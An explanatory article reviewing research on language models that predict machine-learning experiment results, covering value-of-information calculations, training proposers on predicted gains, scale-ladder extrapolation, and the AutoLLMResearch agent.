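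Someone who runs experiments to make questions can avoid publication bias by choosing the changes before seeing any results and keeping every result, including failures. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* urges laboratories to preserve experiments that did not improve performance, because records of past experiments can improve predictions and guide later research.

Purpose-made experiments can still be a biased sample of research, because the sample depends on who proposes them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some models' proposed improvements worked much more often than those of other models. A predictor trained on one proposer's ideas could learn that proposer's success rate and be too optimistic about another's ideas. This bias is much easier to deal with than the bias from missing papers, because the experimenter can measure each proposer's success rate and mix ideas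 from several proposers.

### A new kind of research

Mule and colleagues tested their models on 705 pairs of ideas from outside language processing, including speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The trained versions scored between 41% and 49%, while GPT-5 without this training scored 46%. The small model they trained had scored 13% before training, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often changed its answer when the order of the two ideas changed. Training made its answers more useful in new fields, but it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment about ideas and how much from greater consistency.

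These scores are far below the 77.1% on language tasks. Some of the drop occurs because this test includes pairs with nearly equal scores. But the supervised model scored 71% on the hardest language pairs and only 46% here, so much of what it learned was probably specific to language research. On the 52 pairs in which both ideas dated from 2025 or later, the best trained version got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25.

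Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *AI Research Preference Models*. They developed instructions for choosing between candidate programs on image, video and audio tasks, then used them on text and tabular tasks. An agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. They kept the language model's weights frozen and gave it results from earlier programs on the same task. The way of comparing candidates therefore carried over between fields, but the knowledge about each task came from that task's own results. They ranked candidates because they had found forecasts of exact scores unreliable.

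*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) does train the weights, using automatically generated machine-learning tasks. The resulting agents improved on separate research benchmarks. They also consistently proposed better settings on their first attempt when given a small language model's training script and some initial observations, which suggests some improvement in judgment. The overall benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because an agent can raise them by writing better code without predicting results any better.

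The evidence is weakest for transfer to a new kind of research. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, skill at forecasting losses did not carry over to forecasting rewards, even though both come from training language models. A laboratory entering a new field may have to rely mostly on the general knowledge that models can apply without records, which Bansal and colleagues measured.

A more direct test would need few new experiments, because the Amazon-led corpus already covers several kinds of research. Someone could give a predictor only the pretraining records and ask it about the code experiments. They could then train a second predictor on the same records and compare the two. So far, the researchers have reported transfer only among the five small language models.

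## What happens when predictions are used to choose or reward experiments?

A laboratory can use predictions to choose which experiments to run, or as rewards when it trains a model to propose experiments. Both uses favour the ideas with the best predicted results, which are the predictions most likely to be too optimistic.

### When an experiment is worth running

An experiment is worth running when its result is uncertain and could change a decision. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to include a change in a large training run. The change saves $100,000 of computing if it works and wastes $60,000 if it doesn't. A $10,000 test would show for certain whether the change works.

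If a predictor gives the change a 50% chance of working, including it untested is worth 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $60,000 = $20,000 on average. If the laboratory tests first, it includes the change only when it works, which is worth 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000. The difference of $30,000 is the value of information, so the test is worth its price. In general,

value of information = average payoff of the best decision after seeing the result − payoff of the best decision now.

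| What the predictor expects | Include untested | Test first, before paying for the test | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of saving $100,000, otherwise wastes $60,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 95% chance of saving $100,000, otherwise wastes $60,000 | $92,000 | $95,000 | $3,000 |
| Equal chances of saving $20,000 or $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The second test isn't worth $10,000 because the result is nearly certain. The third is worthless even though the result is very uncertain, because the laboratory would include the change either way.

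Small experiments rarely settle a question. If a cheap test of the first change gives the right answer 80% of the time, the value of information falls from $30,000 to $14,000. If it is right only 60% of the time, the value is zero, because the laboratory would include the change whatever the result. Even after a bad result, including it would be worth 0.4 × $100,000 − 0.6 × $60,000 = $4,000 on average. The test has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to affect the decision.

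Overconfidence loses money for the same reason. If the predicted chance is 95% but the real chance is 50%, the laboratory skips the test and gets $20,000 on average, instead of the $40,000 it would have averaged after paying for the test. A predictor can cause this mistake even if it ranks ideas well.

### Choosing the next program to run

Foster and colleagues used predictions to choose which programs a research agent runs in full. Their agent has 24 hours on one H200 chip to write the best program it can for a machine-learning task. Normally it writes one new version of its best program so far and runs it. The modified agent writes 15 new versions, compares them in a knockout tournament and gives only the winner a full run. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes and judges the programs, so the improvement doesn't come from a stronger judge.

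The selector that judged only from the code and earlier results raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. A second selector could also run quick pilot experiments, usually for about five minutes, before choosing. It scored 0.729, even though the pilots used up some of the 24 hours. An ideal selector that ran all 15 versions, without counting the extra time, scored 0.748. The selector without pilots achieved about 42% of the possible improvement, and the one with pilots about 70%. Both reached the ordinary agent's final score after about 15 hours.

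After each pilot, a language model reads the findings and either stops or proposes the next experiment with the highest value of information. It is instructed to favour experiments that could realistically change the current ranking. The model running the pilots tended to stop too early, so the researchers told it that it had 45 minutes when it had only five.

On 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, GPT-5 picked the more promising one 64.7% of the time without pilots. Five minutes of pilots raised this to 78.5%, thirty minutes to 82.8% and four hours to 84.0%. Most of the benefit came from the first five minutes, so a very small experiment can be much more informative than further thought. Pilots were less reliable when they used only a sample of the training data, removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation (artificial variation in the training examples).

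The models' stated reasons also suggest that evidence matters more than general opinions about design. When a model without pilots cited measured results from earlier programs, it chose correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% when it didn't. Choices that cited the network's architecture were correct 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those that didn't.

The improvement in final scores is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming. On a random task, a random run of either modified agent beat a random run of the ordinary agent about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals only just excluded 50%.

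### Training a model on predicted gains

A tournament can only choose among the ideas that a model already has. Lin and colleagues used predictions to train a model to have better ideas. Their method, LM2LM, works as follows:

1. The researchers run 100 experiments on 40 training tasks and store the experimental records. Each task is to improve a particular small language model.
2. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a task and up to eight earlier results, then writes eight proposals.
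3. GPT-6 Sol acts as a research world model. It reads the stored records and predicts the gain from each proposal.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the proposer, using the predicted gains as rewards.
5. After 16, 40 and 64 training steps, the researchers run about 30 to 40 of the highest-rated new proposals and add the real gains to the records that GPT-6 Sol reads.

Training lasted 96 steps and used about 24,600 proposals. The researchers ran only 100 of them, or about one in 250.

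They then tested the proposer on ten new tasks from the same model families as the training tasks, but with different model sizes or amounts of training. Each proposer wrote four proposals in each of 78 research situations, and the researchers ran them all. Sixty situations involved ordinary language models, which write one token at a time and are scored in bits per byte. The other 18 involved diffusion language models, which are scored in nats per token, a similar measure of prediction error.

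| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary models | Harmful proposals | Average gain, diffusion models | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −0.0079 | 70% | −0.042 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, supervised training on 300 records | −0.0122 | 72% | −0.031 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.0065 | 53% | 0.020 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 0.0062 | 30% | 0.049 | 0% |
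| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 0.0171 | 39% | 0.071 | 8% |

The trained model had the highest average gain on both kinds of language model. Supervised training to imitate the proposals in the records worked much less well. Even imitating only the successful proposals gave an average gain of −0.023 on ordinary models. A few hundred past experiments seem too few to teach a model to make good proposals by imitation, but enough to help a strong model judge new ones.

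The trained model led on average, but not consistently. On ordinary models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of situations. Much of its lead came from the Qwen3 family, where its average gain was 0.068 and the next best proposer's was 0.031. Without Qwen3, its average gain was 0.0044, compared with at most 0.0031 for any other proposer. On the NanoChat family, its proposals were slightly harmful on average, while those from GPT-6 Sol with records helped slightly.

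Some of the proposer's skill carried over to a model family it had not trained on. With no Qwen3 experiments in training, its average gain on Qwen3 was 0.054, about four-fifths of the gain with them, though that test covered only 12 research situations.

The real experiments and predictions cost $40,100 and training the proposer cost another $16,100, for a total of about $56,100. That is slightly less than the $60,000 spent on the 300 records in the table, and less than half a percent of the $16 million that the researchers estimated it would cost to test every proposal in a training process of this size.

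### How training finds the predictor's mistakes

Suppose a predictor rates 100 ideas, and each rating is the real gain plus a random error. The real gains and the errors both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating will be about 3.5 on average, but that idea's real gain will average only about 1.8. The predictor is right on average across all 100 ideas, but choosing the top-rated one favors a large positive error as well as a large real gain.

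Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes which ideas the proposer writes. If the predictor overrates some kind of change, the proposer is rewarded for proposing it and does so more often. The old records may contain no similar experiments, in which case nothing in the predictor's prompt would correct the mistake.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by training a second proposer without fresh runs, using the same 100 records. They ran its proposals and checked how often the predictor had ranked pairs of them correctly. Accuracy fell from 0.72 after 16 steps to 0.37 after 128, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With fresh runs, accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69.

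The two proposers were writing different ideas by then, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the fresh records caused the difference. To check, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol rate the proposals from the version with fresh runs again, using only the original 100 records. After 96 training steps, accuracy was 0.46 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones, so the updated records did make the predictor more accurate.

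One change to NanoChat, which alters how much text the model processes before each weight update, shows how accuracy can fall below chance. The original records had no example of this change, and GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of about +1, while its real reward was about −1.5. Without fresh runs, the share of NanoChat proposals that included it rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. When a harmful change is in most proposals and gets a high rating, the few proposals without it lose comparisons they should win.

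With fresh runs, five of the seven proposals with this change in the first batch made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then rated the change at −1.66, and the share of proposals that included it fell to 8% by step 64.

The choice of proposals to run also mattered. Lin and colleagues trained another version with the same number of fresh runs but picked the proposals at random. Its average gain on ordinary models was 0.0108, compared with 0.0171 when they ran the top-rated proposals. The first random batch didn't include the NanoChat change, so the mistake went uncorrected until the second batch, and the change reached 80% of NanoChat proposals.

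This makes sense in terms of value of information. If the predictor rates a bad idea highly, training will produce many more like it, and one real result can prevent that. Testing a bad idea that the predictor already rates low adds little, because training would have moved away from such ideas anyway.

Random runs can even do harm, because a single record can mislead a predictor when no other record contradicts it. One random batch included a change to how OLMo-3 models combine information from different tokens, and the change happened to help on the task where the researchers ran it. GPT-6 Sol began to reward the change, which eventually appeared in 53% of proposals for new OLMo-3 tasks, where it made the models worse by 0.0164 bits per byte on average.

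The comparison between top-rated and random runs is less conclusive than the fall in accuracy. In another version, the researchers made no fresh runs and instead added 100 more ordinary records before training. Its average gain was 0.0148, which was higher than with random fresh runs and not far below the full method. This suggests that fresh evidence about the proposer's current ideas isn't always better than old evidence. However, the researchers seem to have trained each version only once, so luck may account for part of these differences.

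### Mixing predicted and real rewards

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) actually ran a larger share of the experiments. They trained two small agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to write programs for Kaggle competitions. A copy of the same model without this training predicted how well each program would do. The researchers also ran every program in about one group in ten.

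They divide the predictor's mistakes into random noise and systematic bias. Averaging over more predictions reduces the noise but not the bias. For example, if the predictor always adds ten points to programs that use a large neural network, more predictions will repeat the same mistake. They derive a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible score. With predicted rewards alone, this limit includes a term that is proportional to the square of the largest bias and does not shrink with longer training.

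To reduce bias, the method compares predicted scores with real ones, then adjusts all later predictions. For example, if programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really score 0.6 on average, it changes later predictions of 0.8 to 0.6. To reduce the effect of noise, it gives more weight to the groups with real results, up to four times as much when the predictions are unreliable.

The table shows the average position on the leaderboards of 14 competitions that were not used in training, as a percentile. Higher is better.

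| Rewards used in training | 4B agent: GPU-hours | 4B agent: percentile | 9B agent: GPU-hours | 9B agent: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real results only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and some real results, uncorrected | – | 13.5 | – | 16.8 |
| Predictions and some real results, corrected | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

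Agents trained on predictions alone improved about 71% as much as those trained on real results, with less than a third of the computing. Adding a few real results without the corrections helped only slightly. With both corrections, the agents did a little better than those trained entirely on real results. It's hard to see why partly predicted rewards would be better than real ones, so it's safer to conclude that the method matched ordinary training with roughly a third of the computing.

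The correction for bias can raise or lower scores, but it can't reverse their order. If the predictor consistently scores a harmful change above the better option, as GPT-6 Sol did on NanoChat, the correction can at most make the two scores equal. Lin and colleagues' method can reverse the order because it gives the predictor the results of trying the change.

The agents may also have learned more about writing working code than about choosing good ideas. Seven of the predictor's eight checks on each program are about whether it will run in time and produce a valid submission, and only the last is about the quality of the solution.

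### Are better predictors better experimenters?

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, TasteVal, measures experimenting separately from coding, because the Researcher only describes experiments and a Coder runs them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the Researcher never sees its code. One monitor checks each request before the Coder reads it, and another checks each report before the Researcher reads it.

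This separation doesn't seem to make models perform worse. Opus 4.8 needed about as much compute to reach a given score when it did both jobs itself as when it worked through a separate Coder.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the benchmark calculates the multiplier at the lower of the two final scores. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's, including the expert's pay.

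Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had moved by 0.02 on average from one experiment to the next, a prediction off by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5.

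Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. The researchers reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have had an error of at least 0.211. The best models have an error of around 0.41, which closes about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. The error has been falling by about 0.05 a year, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

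Newer models are therefore better at both predicting and experimenting, but this is weak evidence that one skill causes the other, because newer models are better at almost everything. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report whether better predictors are also better experimenters among models of the same age. The two skills also seem to have improved at different rates. The multiplier has grown much faster since December 2025, while a single smooth curve fits the fall in prediction error fairly well.

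Foster and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that prediction improves research. They changed how the agent chose programs but kept the model that wrote them the same, and better choices led to better final scores. They also found a correlation of 0.55 between how well a run chose its programs and its final score, but this is less convincing because choosing a program that happens to score highly raises both measures.

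Jaffe and Sherburn found similar but inconclusive evidence when they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance which results would make it stop an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the 95% interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. It also read more of the literature, which could have helped just as much as the predictions.

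Good experimenting also takes skills that a prediction test doesn't measure. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it could build on a result that was due to chance even if it predicted scores well.

Another of these skills is deciding what to measure. In four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, so the models had to choose their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but most real research lacks a ready-made score, and a predictor trained to forecast a given score gets no practice at choosing what to measure.

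### Can judgment replace exploration?

A common objection to this approach is that better judgment can't replace exploration. A model can't work out facts about an unfamiliar system that nobody has observed, however well it reasons. Its judgment comes from past experiments and goes out of date as a field moves on. This is a problem for the Tastularity argument, which involves a hypothetical researcher with good enough taste to work out the next design from experiments others have already run.

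The usual reply is that prediction is meant to make exploration more efficient and doesn't have to replace it. A laboratory can skip experiments with obvious results and run more of the uncertain ones. Lin and colleagues' results support both the objection and the reply. Without new experiments, their predictor became worse than guessing, but a few dozen at a time were enough to keep it useful.

The reply still leaves a limit on how much prediction can speed up research. If half of a project's computing goes to experiments whose results nobody can predict, perfect predictions for the other half can at most double the project's speed. Better judgment raises this limit if it also finds more informative experiments, but the unpredictable experiments still take time.

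A more practical danger is that an agent will use predictions to avoid exploring. Suppose the best change found so far has a gain of 0.010. A small variation on it will almost certainly reach 0.012. An unusual idea has a 90% chance of making the model worse by 0.020 and a 10% chance of a gain of 0.100. Its median and average gains are both negative, so an agent that picks the highest predicted gain will never try it. But if the experiment fails, the agent can keep the current best change. Testing the unusual idea therefore improves on the current best by 0.1 × (0.100 − 0.010) = 0.009 on average, while testing the small variation adds only 0.002.

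Lin and colleagues' predictor estimates the median gain, so their method could miss ideas like this. Running only the top-rated proposals also leaves some mistakes uncorrected, because the predictor gets no results for ideas it wrongly rated low. They partly make up for this by giving small bonuses to kinds of change that the proposer has rarely suggested. Foster and colleagues instruct their judge to look for gaps in what the agent has tried and to consider where a program could lead after several more improvements. Neither group tested how much these measures help.

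The models tested so far have succeeded without much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a completely new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, and 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods. On problems that take 40 GPU-hours, choosing well among known ideas is evidently enough to match experts. To test whether this is also true of less familiar problems, a laboratory could reserve some runs for ideas its predictors disagree on and compare the results with those from the top-rated ideas.

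## How can a model be trained to extrapolate from small runs to large ones?

Most of the predictors described so far were tested on experiments about as large as the ones they learned from. A scale ladder, a series of comparable experiments with increasing model size or amount of training data, can supply questions about larger runs. An experimenter tests the same options on every rung, gives the predictor the results from the lower rungs, and asks it to predict the results on the next one. With rungs at 4 million, 34 million, 134 million and 1 billion parameters, the predictor might train on questions about the 134 million rung and finally be tested on the 1 billion rung.

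The predictor's training data has to exclude results from the largest runs, because a predictor trained on results at 1 billion parameters doesn't have to extrapolate to that size. *Skaling* (2026), which compares formulas for predicting loss, holds back the three largest model sizes in one of its grids, plus seven runs with up to 25 billion parameters.

Those top rungs use most of the compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one run at 1B parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M or 65,536 runs at 4M. Testing 100 options on all three lower rungs would therefore take about as much compute as 1.7 runs at 1B, while testing only ten of them on the top rung would take ten runs at that size.

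Some of the compute saved by using small models should go into tuning them, because they are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4M parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134M. When they tried 4 settings per model size, the losses followed no visible trend. Trying 16 was still too few for a reliable trend, but 256 gave an accurate one. If the models are poorly tuned, a predictor may learn which option happened to get a good learning rate.

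### Extending a curve

The simplest way to answer a ladder question is to fit a power law to the lower rungs:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute used. E is the loss that remains however much compute is added. A sets the size of the loss that more compute can remove, and α sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a training recipe, X, has losses of 3.60, 2.80 and 2.40 with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The loss fell by 0.80 and then by 0.40, so each drop is half the previous one. The next should be 0.20, which gives a loss of 2.20 at 1,000 units. All the later drops add up to another 0.20, so the floor is 2.00.

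If seed noise raises the third measurement from 2.40 to 2.42, the drops become 0.80 and 0.38, and the next predicted drop is 0.18. The prediction for 1,000 units rises to 2.24, and the estimated floor rises to 2.08. An error of 0.02 in the measurement therefore causes an error of about 0.04 in the prediction and about 0.08 in the floor.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains more generally that an error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast goes beyond the data, and that estimating the floor adds uncertainty. Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to independent samples of runs with 4M to 34M parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Their well-tuned small runs predicted losses accurately across about one order of magnitude, and they advise against relying on the curves much beyond that range.

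### When the better option changes with scale

A second recipe, Y, starts out better than X but improves more slowly.

| Computing | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.27 | Y |
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.67 | Y |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.37 | Y |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.20 | 2.22 | X |

Y wins on every rung tested so far, but its lead shrinks from 0.33 to 0.13 to 0.03. On the next rung, X should gain 0.20 and Y 0.15. That difference of 0.05 is larger than Y's remaining lead of 0.03, so X should overtake Y.

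A predictor can only learn to spot shrinking leads if its training questions include some reversals, and noise affects those questions most. If X's third loss were 2.42, as in the example above, its predicted loss would be 2.24 and Y would seem to stay ahead. Repeated runs are therefore most useful on the rungs where two options are close.

In real training runs, the setting that works best for a small model can be much worse for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how many times to repeat a limited supply of specialised text mixed with ordinary web text, in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. On a collection of mathematical writing, 16 repetitions beat 8 for a model with 50M parameters. At 80M, 8 repetitions were better by 0.104 nats, and at 520M they were better by about 0.5 nats, in all twelve comparisons between matched seeds.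 Repetition eventually raises the loss on new text, and in their model of the results, this harm grows faster with model size than the benefit does.

Using the 80M model's best count at 520M raised the loss by 0.854 nats on medical papers and 2.492 nats on legal cases. For comparison, X's loss in the table falls by only 1.20 over a hundredfold increase in compute.

These experiments would make a good training case. A predictor could get the results at 35M and 50M, answer a question about 80M, and then be tested at 520M. The rule "use fewer repetitions for larger models" would not be enough, because 4 repetitions were worse than 8 at 520M. A simple formula fitted to the smaller models wrongly chose 4.

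Wang and Kanamori had more success with a less ambitious method. They fitted a trend to the gap between each repetition count and the best count as models grew, then shortlisted the three most promising counts to test on the larger model. For both medical and legal text, the shortlist included the best of the seven tested counts at 200M and at 520M. Keeping the three best counts from the 80M model would have missed the best one at 520M, raising the loss by 0.213 nats on the medical text and 0.658 nats on the legal text. A good shortlist may be enough for a laboratory that can do a few large runs.

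### What a predictor has to beat

A model may answer ladder questions correctly just by extending a curve or assuming that the winner on the last rung will win again. Both are easy to do without a language model, so a predictor should get credit for judgment only when it predicts more accurately than these two methods.

Picking the option that does best in small runs is often hard to beat. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. In about 80% of pairs of collections, the one that was better at 150M parameters was also better at 1B. The paper also tested eight ways of fitting curves to results from several sizes, and none predicted the better collection more accurately for the same amount of compute.

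An accuracy of 80% on these pairs would therefore not be evidence of skill. Even a predictor that catches half of the reversals and wrongly predicts a reversal in only 10% of the other pairs would have an accuracy of just 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. It makes more sense to report accuracy separately for the pairs that reverse and those that don't, after excluding pairs whose order changes between seeds.

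The baseline a fitted curve provides depends on the form someone chooses for the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared placing normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, before each block ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm worked better at the sizes they tested. When they let the two designs have different floors, meaning the lowest value each curve approaches, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually do better. When they assumed a shared floor, the curves predicted that pre-norm would remain better. They favoured pre-norm, which is also today's standard practice, partly because it was easier to tune. To test a predictor fairly, researchers should fix the form of the curve before anyone sees the results at the largest size.

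One method is to train a model to correct a fitted curve. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) first fitted a standard curve to the best run at each combination of model size and data. They then trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict how far each run would end from the curve, given the run's full settings. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* retrained this model, called NCPL, for its own tests.

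They trained the language model on 3,225 runs with models of up to 430M parameters and tested it on models of up to 1.2B. Its average error was 0.022 on one collection of larger runs, compared with 0.044 for the curve alone, and 0.017 on another collection with more varied settings, compared with 0.024. But the curve is easy to beat when the learning rate varies, because it predicts the same result for every learning rate. Decision trees did nearly as well as the language model on the first collection, with an error of 0.025, but did worse than the curve on the second. For choosing a learning rate and batch size (the amount of data processed before each weight update), the language model only matched a formula designed for that purpose.

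The same idea would work for any ladder question, with the reward equal to the curve's error minus the predictor's error. A predictor that copies the curve would then get zero, and one that correctly predicts a bend in the curve would get a positive reward.

The best evidence that a language model can beat the rule of keeping the current leaders comes from forecasting the rest of a run, with no change in model size. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, GPT-5.6 Sol saw the first fifth of every run in ten groups of pretraining runs and chose one run per group to continue. The gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its group averaged no more than 1% of the group's range. The rule had to continue a quarter or half of the runs to get that close, and GPT-5.6 Sol's choices used 34% to 43% less training than that. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its forecasts were no better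 than the rule.

### AutoLLMResearch

AutoLLMResearch (May 2026) is the most direct attempt to train a language model to use small experiments to configure large ones. Guo and colleagues trained agents with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on four kinds of decision. For each decision, an agent gets one to five tries to find a good configuration, and after each try it receives the recorded result from the team's lookup table, LLMConfig-Gym.

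| Task | What the agent chooses | Training experiments | Test experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A model shape from a list of about 20 | Medium GPT-2-style models | Large ones, up to 1.55B parameters |
| Pretraining | Learning rate and batch size | 60M–537M parameters, 2B–8B tokens | 215M–537M parameters, 20B–100B tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | One of 18 combinations of settings | 3B model, 256 examples | Same 3B model, 768 or 1,536 examples |
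| Data mixture | A mixture of fine-tuning data from a list of about 16 | 3B model | 7B model |

The most useful idea is to train and test the agent on different pairs of adjacent scales. In training, the prompt contains the best configurations from low-scale experiments, and the agent chooses one for a medium-scale experiment. In testing, the prompt contains the best configurations from medium-scale experiments, and the agent chooses one for a high-scale experiment. With data mixtures, for example, it practises going from a 0.5B model to a 3B model and is tested on going from 3B to 7B. The agent therefore practises extrapolating to a larger scale without ever training on the largest one.

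The reward depends on every try. If the agent makes T tries, the reward is

−(sum of the shortfalls from the best score) / (T × (best score − worst score)).

Suppose the best available accuracy is 80% and the worst is 40%, and three tries reach 70%, 76% and 78%. The shortfalls are 10, 4 and 2 points, so the reward is −16 / (3 × 40) ≈ −0.13. The best possible set of tries would bring the reward as close to zero as the available scores allow. Repeating a configuration or giving an invalid answer gives a reward of −1. Counting every try makes it hard to score well through one lucky guess, but it also penalises an agent for using an early try to learn something, even if that leads to a better final choice.

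Guo and colleagues trained the agent in two stages. First, they sampled 20 attempts at each training problem and kept those that found the best configuration. When all 20 failed, they took the most successful attempt, removed its last one or two tries, told the model the right answer, and had it write a continuation that ended with that answer. They trained the agent to imitate all these attempts, a step they call policy distillation. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with the regret-based reward.

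Reinforcement learning alone worked less well because the agent often settled on a mediocre configuration and lost track of the instructions during long attempts. Distillation gives the agent successful examples to start from. However, a model that already knew the answer wrote the reasoning in some of those examples, so the agent may learn to write plausible reasons for a good configuration without learning to find one.

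The scores in the table below use a slightly different regret, which counts only the agent's best try. A regret of 0 means that try matched the best score any method reached, and 1 means it matched the worst.

| 4B agent | Average regret | Valid calls to the lookup table | Distinct configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without lower-scale results | 0.302 | – | – |
| Untrained, with lower-scale results | 0.247 | 82.3% | 80.2% |
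| Reinforcement learning only | 0.190 | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| Distillation only | 0.144 | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.035 | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Training cut the untrained agent's regret by about 86%. The trained agents also had lower average regret than GPT-5 and other large models, which Guo and colleagues prompted to tune each experiment. Those models seem to have started every task without the lower-scale results, so this comparison doesn't show that a small trained agent extrapolates better than a large untrained one.

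### From 2 billion to 20 billion tokens

In one example, an agent had to choose the learning rate for a 537M-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Before training, the agent reasoned that more tokens call for a higher learning rate, ignored model size, and chose 0.0055. During training on runs with 2 billion tokens, it learned that larger models need lower learning rates and that more tokens allow slightly higher ones. After training, it chose 0.00195, and its result was 0.67% better. In a separate set of runs on the same task, the trained agent found the best configuration on the list by its second try.

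The choice was good, but the agent's explanation doesn't support it. The agent recalled that the best rates were 0.00195 for a 268M model and 0.00069 for a 429M model, and concluded that the best rate for a 537M model should fall between them. But 537M is larger than both, so by the agent's own rule the rate should start below 0.00069. The agent then said that the extra tokens called for a slight increase, but chose a rate nearly three times 0.00069.

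A simple formula gets close to the same answer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran the pretraining experiments that LLMConfig-Gym uses for this task, and found that the best learning rate is about

1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For this model the formula gives 0.00155, between two rates on the agent's list, 0.00138 and 0.00195. The comparison favours the formula, because Li and colleagues reserved only the 1B-parameter and 100B-token runs for testing, so runs like this one helped to fit it. A fair baseline would fit the same formula to only the runs that the agent trained on. Guo and colleagues did not include a fitted formula among their baselines, though one was available for this task, and *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) shows that formulas fitted to small models can predict larger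 ones for data mixtures too.

The rule about tokens also depends on how the batch size is set. Under Li and colleagues' formula, which assumes the best batch size for each amount of data, the best learning rate roughly doubles with ten times as many tokens. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that when the batch size stays fixed, the best learning rate falls by roughly 44% for a tenfold increase in tokens. An agent trained on one kind of run could apply its rule to the other and move the learning rate in the wrong direction.

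The architecture task raises a similar doubt. In training, the agent could choose a width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token) of 256, 512 or 1,024. In the test, the options were 320, 640 and 1,280. The untrained agent picked the smallest each time, while the trained one picked the middle and got a much better balance of accuracy and computation. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to balance the two, but it could also have learned to pick the middle option, which would work just as well here. A test where the best width was the largest or smallest option would distinguish between these explanations.

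### When the small-scale optimum is the worst choice

Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when small experiments are misleading. For the reinforcement learning task, they trained an agent only on small experiments in which the best learning rate (0.00001, for example) was the worst one for the large experiments. They compared the agent with NAP, an earlier method that trains a neural network on past tuning experiments.

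NAP's regret rose to about 0.43. The language-model agent also got worse, but it still did better than NAP. The agent recovered quickly when Guo and colleagues added less misleading small experiments, and with the full training set its regret was about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for NAP.

This is good evidence that the agent is less easily misled than NAP, but weaker evidence that it can predict reversals. The misleading experiments contained no sign of a shrinking lead, so the agent could not have used them to work out where the order would change. It may have done better because language models learn in their original training that high learning rates often make reinforcement learning unstable. A direct test would be to train the agent on ladders where the best option changes between the low and medium rungs, then ask it about new options whose order changes higher up.

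### What the agent learned and what the prompt supplied

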